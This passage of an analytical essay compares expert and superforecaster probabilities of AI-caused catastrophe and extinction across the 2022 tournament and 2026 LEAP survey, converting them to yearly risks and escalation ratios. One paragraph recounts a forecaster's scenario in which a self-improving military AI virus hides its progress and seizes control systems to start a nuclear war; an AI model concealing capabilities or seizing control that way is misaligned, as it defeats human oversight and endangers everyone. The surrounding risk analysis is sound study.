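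People who follow AI closely have since done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills, forecasting 62% when the actual score was 82%.

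They did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

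Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on these real-world effects. For benchmarks, they could extend published trends, and the deadline was only a year away. Forecasts of catastrophe are entirely about real-world effects, so the misses on those effects are more relevant to them than the successes on benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

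### Advanced AI by 2060

The tournament's longer AI timelines already look much too slow. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a 90% range from 2035 to 2120 around the superforecasters' date of 2060 for "advanced AI", and from 2029 to 2100 around the nine AI experts' date of 2046. To count, a single publicly known system had to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person
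- answer questions competently across many expert fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

By late 2026, AI systems could easily meet the second and third criteria. The other two are harder to judge, because a single system has to meet all four and developers have little commercial reason to train their best models on an old video game. If any system meets all four before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Today's AI is far closer to meeting the criteria than anyone should have expected if 2060 was a good forecast.

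Even forecasts from 2026 already look too low. When LEAP's eighth survey opened in April, the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Mythos preview had nearly reached that level by 8 May, before the survey closed.

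Superforecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner, too. In that survey, their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts' date. In the tournament, their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. The panels had different members and used different definitions, but the 2026 definition is stricter.

Some of the old AGI timelines were inconsistent even at the time. FRI surveyed the tournament's participants again between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey, which did not reward accuracy, defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and the median AI expert 20%. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would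 arise within 50 years.

The superforecasters' answers on economic growth were also inconsistent as a group. Hadshar reports that they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance for before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

### What the slow timelines mean for catastrophe forecasts

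The superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk don't seem to be due only to their expecting powerful AI too late. In the same survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median for extinction by 2100 only from 0.225% to 1%, half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption.

The median forecasts of a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives imply roughly a 0.13% chance of both. That leaves about 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.225% for worlds where AGI doesn't arrive by then.

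AGI in 2030 would carry more risk by 2100 than AGI in 2070, because it would leave 40 more years for something to go wrong. Hadshar also gives the survey's answers for 2200, which help to estimate the difference. With AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate rises from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. Forty extra years at that rate would add 0.8 points. The experts' estimate rises only from 6% to 7%, so unlike the superforecasters, they expect most of the danger to come soon after AGI.

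This calculation assumes that an early arrival is no more dangerous per year than a late one. But LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

FRI asked for these conditional forecasts only about extinction. If the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for a catastrophe also rose a little over fourfold, it would reach about 9%. The increase would probably be smaller, because the catastrophe forecast should depend less on timelines than the extinction forecast does. For example, a faulty AI warning system could start an accidental nuclear war without AGI.

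The 1% estimate may itself be unreliable, because people who misjudged how fast AI would improve may also have misjudged the harm it could do. Several of the sceptics' arguments in the tournament were about the limits of AI's abilities. But the experts also underestimated AI, though by less, and neither group has shown that it can forecast harm from systems more capable than people. These errors are a good reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates severalfold, but a weaker reason to adopt the experts' estimates instead.

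### Probabilities too small to score

If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen, the outcome barely helps us judge who was closer. For that we would need many independent events of the same kind. Even if each had a 1% chance, there would be a 37% chance that none of a hundred happened and a 5% chance that none of three hundred did. Karger made the same point to Rodriguez and Harris about one-in-a-billion events. Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be tested this way.

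Extinction questions also distort forecasters' incentives, because nobody would be alive to receive a score if extinction happened. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a comment that some users of the forecasting site Metaculus have joked about betting low on such questions for this reason. FRI's reciprocal scoring was meant to avoid this problem, though it rewards knowledge of other forecasters.

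People's answers can differ enormously when there is no way to score small probabilities. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 and converted them to annual risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, the middle 90% of the answers above zero range from about one in a million to about 37%. Grilo also averaged the forecasts using four common methods, and the highest result for annual AI risk was 22 times the lowest.

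Seven of the 163 answers were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Five superforecasters also gave zero to extinction from any cause. Taken literally, zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, and some scoring rules would give it an infinite penalty if the event happened. Grilo supposes these forecasters meant "astronomically low", which is surely right for most of them.

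A zero hardly affects the median, because it counts the same as any other low answer, but it distorts the implied chance that a catastrophe escalates to extinction more. If a forecaster gives 2% to catastrophe and zero to extinction, that implied chance is zero, though they may have meant one in a thousand or one in a billion. If they give zero to both, the ratio is undefined.

Rounding causes a similar problem because it can change small estimates by a larger proportion. Someone who believes 0.3% but writes 1% has more than tripled their estimate, while rounding 12% to 10% lowers it by only a sixth.

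### Percentages and odds

The tournament's public survey suggests that the format of a question can affect forecasts more than any argument about AI. FRI recruited several hundred respondents through the online platform Prolific. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 2% when they first answered in percentages, but fell to 1 in 30 million when the format changed.

FRI asked the same respondents again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of rare events and requesting odds of the form "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

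The format and the examples changed at the same time, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement disagreed about which had lowered the answers. One pointed out that people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, so "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in 1,000" sounds high. Another thought the long list of very rare events had more effect, and offered to bet on it. That reader suggested showing one group rare events in percentages and another group common events in odds.

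Some respondents simply picked the lowest number on the list. This gives some support to the second reader's view, though Karger noted that they might just have meant that the risk was very low.

The lower answers aren't obviously better. The superforecasters put extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at 0.0043%, about 1 in 23,000. The public's answer of 1 in 15 million is about 650 times lower, even though it covers all causes. People probably guessed too high when they answered 5% and too low when they saw the list.

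Reference events can help people estimate a probability when there is a correct answer. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, whereas it's hard to say which events should be more or less likely than extinction from AI.

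The format would probably affect experts and superforecasters less, but even a thousandfold drop would cut the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI to roughly 1 in 260,000.

The ratio between the public's two answers changed far less than the answers themselves. The median for AI risk was 40% of the median for total risk when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one survey and uses ratios of medians, but it suggests that people may be better at comparing two remote dangers than at estimating the probability of either. The format should also distort forecasts of catastrophe less than forecasts of extinction, because answers like 2% or 12% are closer to the probabilities that people use in ordinary life.

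### What is known about long-range forecasting

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement wrote that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, and that Tetlock had been sceptical of longer-range forecasts. Hadshar finds only limited evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, and on whether experts or superforecasters should be better at making them. When Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2022, they described existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

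Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a reason to expect that predicting AI's effects on society over the next 75 years will be hard. Thousands of economists have studied why some countries grew rich, and they still disagree even though they have the data. They also can't say how much the internet contributed to growth over the past 30 years. Predicting AI's effects is a harder problem of the same kind, and forecasters don't have the data.

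FRI hopes the tournament will eventually provide better evidence. It plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, to see whether the people who do well on shorter-range forecasts also do well on longer-range ones. Until then, anyone who prefers one group's forecast for 2100 is relying on their judgement of the arguments or the people, with no record of 75-year forecasts to support it.

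### What 2030 can settle

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, but the results will help very little in judging forecasts of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe on that scale a 0.01% chance by 2030, and the AI experts gave it 0.35%, so both groups thought it very unlikely. If none happens, a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would raise their confidence in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.1%.

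Lower thresholds give more information, because forecasters can reasonably expect the event to happen within a few years. One forecaster might give a 10% chance to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths by 2030, and another might give it 50%. If you trust them equally at first, your confidence in the first should rise from 50% to 64% if no such event happens, and your confidence in the second should rise to 83% if one does. Events of this size could also happen several times, which would let researchers compare forecasts of how many there will be.

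The Forecasting Research Institute made the 2026 panel's views easier to test by asking about a smaller harm event as well as the death of a tenth of humanity. The outcome will be more useful for comparing individuals than groups, because the median expert and the median superforecaster gave the smaller event similar probabilities for 2050, 62% and 70%.

Some of the tournament's other questions for 2030 should separate the groups better. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. The evidence will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91, if he doesn't. FRI will also learn whether any use of nuclear weapons caused heavy casualties, and how many international health emergencies killed at least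 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

Forecasts of AI catastrophes depend partly on how often serious failures grow until they kill hundreds of millions of people. Even a perfect record of forecasting AI accidents that kill 50 people would not test a forecaster's judgment of this, though it would show that the forecaster knows how often AI systems fail badly.

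## How the probabilities spread over 2030, 2050 and 2100

The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were tiny, but both groups' medians rose steeply for later dates. Hadshar gives cumulative figures for all three deadlines, so the 2100 forecast includes the chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

| AI-caused harm | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
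| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger and colleagues' 2025 article describes the experts as more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. In percentage points, the gap on catastrophe grows from a third of a point for 2030 to almost ten points for 2100. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' forecast of catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, seven times for 2050 and a little under six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 for 2030 to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100.

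The experts and superforecasters disagreed partly about when the danger would come. If the experts' risk is spread evenly between the dates they answered for, their median reaches 2.13% in about 2038, after 16 years. That is the superforecasters' median for the full 78 years to 2100.

### From cumulative forecasts to risk per year

The three deadlines divide the century into very unequal periods. The tournament ended in October 2022, which leaves about eight years to the end of 2030, then 20 years to 2050 and 50 to 2100. To compare the periods, subtract each forecast from the next one and divide by the number of years. For the experts' forecasts of catastrophe:

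- 2023–2030: 0.35% over 8 years is 0.04 percentage points a year
- 2031–2050: 5% − 0.35% = 4.65 points over 20 years, or 0.23 a year
- 2051–2100: 12% − 5% = 7 points over 50 years, or 0.14 a year

The same steps give the other rows, all in percentage points a year:

| AI-caused harm | Group | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
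| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.007 |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.0025 | 0.054 | 0.038 |

These are the chances that the first catastrophe, or extinction, falls in an average year of the period. They slightly understate the danger in a year that people reach without a catastrophe, because some of the probability has already gone to futures where one happened earlier. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* corrects for this when converting the tournament's pandemic forecasts into yearly risks. With *P₁* as the forecast for the earlier date, *P₂* for the later date and *n* years between them:

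Risk per year = 1 − ((1 − *P₂*) / (1 − *P₁*))^(1/*n*)

For the experts in 2031–2050, 0.95 divided by 0.9965 is 0.9533, whose 20th root is 0.9976, so the annual risk is 0.24% instead of 0.23%. For 2051–2100 it is 0.15% instead of 0.14%. The other rows hardly change.

The yearly risk of catastrophe peaks in 2031–2050 for both groups, with or without the correction. It then falls by about a fifth for the superforecasters and by about two fifths for the experts.

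### Why the risk seems to fall after 2050

The superforecasters expected advanced AI around 2060. If they believed that the danger was greatest when AI first became very powerful, and passed once the disaster had happened or people had learned to control the technology, they should have rated it higher after 2050 than before.

The choice of dates may explain the fall better. A forecaster with only a general sense that the risk grows with time might answer 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which looks like a steady progression. The periods are eight, 20 and 50 years long, so these answers work out at 0.13, 0.20 and 0.10 percentage points a year, with a peak between 2030 and 2050 even though the forecaster had no opinion about that period.

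Somewhat higher medians for 2100 would remove the peak. The yearly risk would stay level after 2050 if the experts' median for 2100 were about 16% instead of 12%, and the superforecasters' about 2.5% instead of 2.13%. Few people are likely to have done that calculation before answering.

The superforecasters' answers about other dangers, also from Hadshar, allow a partial check. Converted in the same way, they are:

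| Superforecasters' forecast | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe from causes outside human control | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |

Nuclear risk also falls after 2050, by about a third, more than AI risk does. If the spacing of the dates lowers all the later figures, AI's smaller drop could mean that the superforecasters expected AI to become more dangerous relative to nuclear weapons. They judged an AI catastrophe about half as likely as a nuclear one in 2031–2050 and about two thirds as likely in 2051–2100.

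The last row is evidence that the way forecasters handled the dates doesn't explain the whole pattern. The risk from asteroids should be about the same every year, and the superforecasters' extinction forecasts imply almost exactly that, so they could allow for the length of each period when they had a historical rate to work from. They were less careful about natural catastrophes, where the implied yearly risk doubles after 2030 for no obvious reason, so a twofold change between periods may mean very little.

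The biosecurity experts' answers suggest the same. Clancy calculates that their yearly risk of a natural pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity rises from 0.14% before 2030 to 0.21% in 2031–2050, then drops to 0.07% after 2050. Better medicine might explain the drop, but it makes the earlier rise harder to explain. The group had only 14 experts, and Clancy treats the changes as weak evidence because most are much smaller than the spread of opinion.

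The mid-century peak also disappears among the people who best predicted other participants' answers. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 0.46% chance by 2050 and 1.82% by 2100, so the yearly risk they implied rises slightly after 2050, from 0.023 to 0.027 percentage points. The five top-scoring AI experts gave 0.5% and 3%, so the yearly risk they implied doubles after 2050.

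Even if the yearly risk does fall, an average over 50 years doesn't show when the fall starts. All 1.4 points of the superforecasters' risk after 2050 could lie in 2051–2070. The yearly risk in those two decades would then be twice as high as in the previous two, and the risk from 2071 to 2100 would be zero. A forecast for 2070 would have helped to narrow down the timing.

### Extinction comes later for the superforecasters

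Dividing each forecast for 2050 by the one for 2100 gives the share of the century's risk that falls by 2050:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 34% | 8% |
| AI experts | 42% | 37% |

If the risk were the same every year, 36% of it would come by 2050, because that period covers 28 of the 78 years. Three of the four figures are close to 36%, so despite the peak, neither group's catastrophe risk is strongly concentrated in one half of the century. The exception is the superforecasters' extinction risk, more than 90% of which comes after 2050.

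Judging by the tournament's arguments, this may be because a military using ordinary AI could cause a catastrophe long before 2060, while killing almost everyone seemed to require a far more powerful system. The experts expected such systems earlier and thought them more dangerous, so in their view the two risks could arise at about the same time.

The 8% is unreliable, though. The superforecasters separately put the risk of extinction from any cause at 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100, which places 30% of the risk before 2050. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and causes outside human control add up to only 0.04% by 2050. Even adding all the pathogen risk up to 2100 brings the sum to only about 0.05%, a sixth of the 2050 forecast for any cause. For 2100, the separate causes add up to almost half of the forecast for any cause.

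Medians don't have to add up, but a mismatch that large suggests people gave extremely low numbers when they considered one cause at a time over a short period. If the AI forecast for 2050 is too low by the extra factor of almost three, correcting it would raise the share by 2050 to about 20%. That is still well below the 34% for catastrophe, so the superforecasters probably did expect extinction to come later than catastrophe, though by less than the medians imply.

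### The 2026 panel: twelve times the risk by 2030

LEAP's 2026 catastrophe forecasts, which assume either slow or rapid AI progress, have the same three deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Experts' median, AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

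FRI reports a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is about twelvefold. The exact 2030 multiple is sensitive to its small denominator, 0.08% (with 0.1% it would be ten), but it is clearly more than five.

It makes sense that the multiple between the rapid and slow scenarios is larger for 2030, because in the slow scenario AI is still only an assistant by then and there are few ways for it to kill 800 million people. After 2030, risk in the slow scenario can catch up. But the multiple doesn't keep shrinking, as it should if slow progress only delayed powerful AI. Between 2051 and 2100, the rapid scenario adds five percentage points of risk and the slow one adds one.

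The experts may believe that a fast start does lasting damage, for example by leaving the most reckless developers in charge. They may also have simply doubled their 2050 answers to get their 2100 answers, which would keep the multiple at five. In both scenarios the median for 2100 is exactly double the median for 2050.

The twelvefold increase applies to a small part of the risk. Rapid progress adds 0.9 percentage points by 2030, four by 2050 and eight by 2100, so almost nine tenths of the added risk comes after 2030, when the scenarios end.

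The survey took place about four and a half years before the end of 2030, so the probabilities for rapid AI progress average 0.22 percentage points a year up to 2030, 0.20 from 2031 to 2050 and 0.10 after that. For slow progress, the averages are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02. The experts therefore thought that if AI advances quickly, the yearly risk up to 2030 is already as high as in any later period.

### When the first major harm event would come

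LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035.

To convert these into ordinary probabilities, we need to know what "if such an event occurs" covers. FRI's summary doesn't spell it out, but the previous survey offers a clue. There the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in two parts, first the chance of it before 2100 and then the year, assuming it arrives. If the question about harm had the same two parts, the condition is that an event occurs by the end of 2050, and we can multiply:

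| Chance of a major harm event | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.25 × 62% = 15.5% | 0.5 × 62% = 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 × 70% = 17.5% | 0.5 × 70% = 35% | 70% |

If the condition instead means an event at any time, the chances are higher, because the probability that one ever happens must be at least as high as the probability that one happens by 2050. They still can't exceed 25% by 2031 and 50% by 2035, which are the chances if an event is certain to happen eventually.

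FRI's sentence about 2031 doesn't repeat the condition, so a reader could take the one in four as an unconditional probability. That reading is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the experts would be putting 25 percentage points on the five and a half years to the end of 2031 and only six on the four years after that.

All of these figures are approximate because they are products of medians. People who think an event is likely probably also expect it sooner, and multiplying medians doesn't account for this.

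The question asks about the first event, which is more likely to come early than late even if the danger is constant, so "half by 2035" need not mean that the danger is greatest soon. A steady risk of 3.9% a year gives a 62% chance of at least one event by the end of 2050. It gives half of that, 31%, by late 2035, which almost exactly matches the experts' answer, and a quarter, 15.5%, by late 2030, about a year earlier than the experts' date. For the superforecasters, a steady 4.8% a year fits about as well.

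So both groups' answers are consistent with a belief that the yearly risk will hardly change. That is a little surprising, since they also expect AI to become much more capable and to do more of the world's work. They may think better safeguards will make up for wider use, or they may have chosen a date without thinking about yearly risk.

### Comparing 2022 with 2026

The tournament's forecasts can't be compared directly with LEAP's, because each LEAP forecast assumes a particular pace of AI progress, while the tournament's cover every way AI might develop.

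Calculating an overall forecast from LEAP would require the probability of each scenario. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for these probabilities in a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026, using nearly the same scenarios. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days.

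LEAP's missing catastrophe forecast for moderate progress should lie somewhere between the slow and rapid ones. For 2100, that gives a lowest value of 0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 2% + 0.14 × 10% = 3.1%, and a highest value of 0.386 × 2% + 0.474 × 10% + 0.14 × 10% = 6.9%. The table does the same for each date:

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
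| LEAP experts, 2026, rough overall range | 0.2–0.6% | 1.6–3.5% | 3.1–6.9% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The range combines one group's view of AI progress with another group's view of its dangers. Using the superforecasters' scenario probabilities from the same survey (45.0% slow and 12.6% rapid) barely changes the range, which becomes 3.0% to 6.4% for 2100.

Under the question's wording, respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so the economists' 14% may be too high as a probability of rapid progress. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar problem with LEAP's 23% figure. Moving half of the economists' 14% to the slow scenario would lower the range for 2100 by only about half a percentage point.

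On these rough figures, LEAP's experts are less worried about the century than the tournament's AI experts were, but no less worried, and perhaps more worried, about the years to 2030. LEAP's experts had only four and a half of those years left to consider. Scaled to that length of time, the tournament experts' 0.35% becomes about 0.2%, the bottom of LEAP's range.

The difference for 2100 may only reflect who sat on each panel.

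The share of the century's risk that each panel placed before the end of 2050 is a slightly better comparison, because it would not change if a panel were more pessimistic by the same factor at every date. LEAP's experts placed half of their catastrophe risk in that period in both scenarios, compared with 42% for the tournament's AI experts, even though LEAP's experts had fewer years left until 2050. This fits the shorter timelines that forecasters now give for powerful AI, although the doubling of LEAP's probabilities between 2050 and 2100 may simply reflect a habit of answering in round numbers.

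FRI chose the superforecasters by a similar standard both times, so their forecasts would be more comparable, but its 2026 summary leaves out their forecasts of catastrophes.

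## How each group expects harm to scale up

It is hard to say whether superforecasters and experts disagree about whether AI will do serious harm or about how large the harm would become without the superforecasters' 2026 figures for catastrophe. Ordering the existing forecasts by the size of the harm gives a partial answer. The figures for a major harm event come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, and the others are the tournament medians that Hadshar reports.

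| AI-caused harm | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

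The superforecasters are slightly more worried than the experts at the lowest threshold and much less worried at the higher ones. So the two groups seem to agree that AI will do serious harm but disagree about how large that harm will be.

If the superforecasters had been as far below the experts in the top row as they were on catastrophe by 2050, they would have answered 9%. They answered 70%, so the agreement in that row isn't just a result of both numbers being high.

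### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The 2050 forecasts imply that the chance of a major harm event escalating to a catastrophe is 8% (5/62) for the experts and 1% (0.73/70) for the superforecasters. The experts' figure is nearly eight times the superforecasters', but each ratio divides a 2022 forecast by a 2026 forecast from a different panel.

We can partly fix this for the experts. LEAP's own experts gave catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid progress, which imply very roughly a 1.6% to 3.5% chance overall by 2050. Dividing those figures by 62% gives a 3% to 6% chance of escalation, which narrows the gap with the superforecasters to a factor of about 2.5 to 5.5.

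The superforecasters' 1% is harder to fix. They made their catastrophe forecasts before most of the recent progress in AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute later found they had underestimated. To match the LEAP experts' chance of escalation, they would now have to put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 1.8% to 4%. That would be a big increase from their earlier forecast of 0.73%, but not an absurd one, because assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction.

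Nobody asked the tournament's superforecasters about 50 deaths, either. If they would have put the chance at 35% in 2022, their implied chance of escalation was 2% rather than 1%. Changes in the panels and dates could therefore explain most, and possibly all, of the apparent disagreement about escalation.

Studies that asked the same people about harms of several sizes give some independent evidence of this disagreement. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report roughly agreed with him on the chance of a trillion dollars in damage, but thought it far less likely that permanent disempowerment would follow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) biology study, experts and superforecasters also gave similar forecasts for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The adversarial collaboration is less helpful because FRI chose participants who disagreed, and its main questions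 didn't cover small disasters.

The tournament's written arguments also suggest that many forecasters thought even harm well short of extinction would be very hard to cause. Some members of one team applied the argument about logistics, which sceptics mostly used against extinction, to the death of 10% of humanity as well. Another team, considering swarms of small armed drones, pointed out that thermobaric bombs can already kill everyone in an area and that militaries are developing defences against drones. On this view, AI adds new ways to do damage that armies can already do, and that damage falls far short of killing 800 million people.

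More worried forecasters imagined AI skipping intermediate levels of harm by using weapons that already exist. In one scenario, a military project with poor safety rules builds a computer virus that can improve itself and hide its progress. The virus passes a test that requires it to take over control systems and start a nuclear war. It then tries this for real on 1 May, using the day's military parades as cover. A forecaster who finds this plausible has little reason to expect harm to stop at a few thousand deaths, since existing nuclear arsenals are large enough to cause a catastrophe.

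I think the most likely reading is that the groups do disagree about escalation, by less than the eightfold figure suggests.

The two groups' forecasts start to diverge somewhere between 50 deaths and 820 million deaths, but no study has surveyed both groups on enough death tolls in between to show where.

### From a tenth of humanity to extinction

The tournament asked the same people about catastrophe and extinction at the same time, so this step is easier to measure. Dividing the medians gives these implied chances of escalation:

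| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

For 2100, the groups roughly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction, with the experts at 25% and the superforecasters at 18%. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 25% but kept their own forecast of catastrophe, their forecast of extinction would rise only from 0.38% to 0.53%. If they instead kept their 18% but adopted the experts' 12% forecast of catastrophe, it would rise to 2.1%, most of the way to the experts' 3%. Most of the gap on extinction by 2100 therefore comes from disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, rather than about whether it would then kill the rest.

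The experts' forecast of extinction by 2050 is 37 times the superforecasters'. For this date, the gap comes about equally from the groups' different forecasts of catastrophe (a factor of 6.8) and of escalation from catastrophe to extinction (a factor of 5.4). But the superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction looks too low next to their forecast for all causes, and a higher figure would bring the groups closer on escalation too.

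The two groups have nearly identical ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk when only the risk added after 2050 is counted. The superforecasters add 0.35 percentage points of extinction risk and 1.4 points of catastrophe risk, a ratio of 25%. The experts add 1.9 and 7 points, a ratio of 27%. These ratios only approximate the chance that a catastrophe escalates to extinction, because an extinction after 2050 could follow a catastrophe before 2050.

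Similar medians can also hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a forum post that compares forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, includes a Metaculus question on whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will wipe out at least 95% of humanity. The median answer was 50%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 87.5%. The higher median makes sense, since the death of 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million survivors, far more than the tournament's cutoff of 5,000.

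Within the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's answers saw less chance of a catastrophe escalating to extinction. Hadshar's figures for the top-scoring fifth imply a 5% chance for superforecasters and 8% for AI experts by 2100. The superforecasters in that fifth gave almost the same forecast of catastrophe as superforecasters overall (1.82% against 2.13%), but their forecast of extinction was less than a quarter as high. Superforecasters therefore seem to disagree with each other most about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, although this is not where they differ most from AI experts.

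The superforecasters still thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than other kinds to end in extinction. Their forecasts imply an 18% chance for AI, compared with 9% for causes outside human control, 2% for nuclear weapons, about 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. The Oxford participants had also thought extinction was more likely to follow from an AI catastrophe than from other kinds.

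### How fast probability falls with size

The thresholds are so far apart that it helps to measure the fall in probability for each tenfold rise in deaths. If *P₁* is the probability of at least *N₁* deaths and *P₂* the probability of at least *N₂*, then:

Fall per tenfold rise = (*P₁* / *P₂*)^(1 / log₁₀(*N₂* / *N₁*))

For the superforecasters by 2050:

- 820 million deaths is 16.4 million times 50, or 7.2 tenfold rises.
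- The probability falls from 70% to 0.73%, by a factor of 96.
- The 7.2th root of 96 is about 1.9.

On average, then, the superforecasters' probability roughly halves each time the death toll rises tenfold. The other forecasts give:

| Range of deaths | Deadline | Group | Fall per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 1 billion | 2100 | Oxford participants | 1.3 |
| 50 to 820 million | 2050 | Experts | 1.4 |
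| 50 to 820 million | 2050 | Superforecasters | 1.9 |
| A tenth of humanity to extinction | 2050 | AI experts | 4.5 |
| A tenth of humanity to extinction | 2050 | Superforecasters | 24 |
| A tenth of humanity to extinction | 2100 | AI experts | 4 |
| A tenth of humanity to extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters | 5.6 |

The Oxford row uses the medians from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the only one of these with several thresholds based purely on deaths. The rows that start at 50 deaths combine the 2026 and 2022 surveys.

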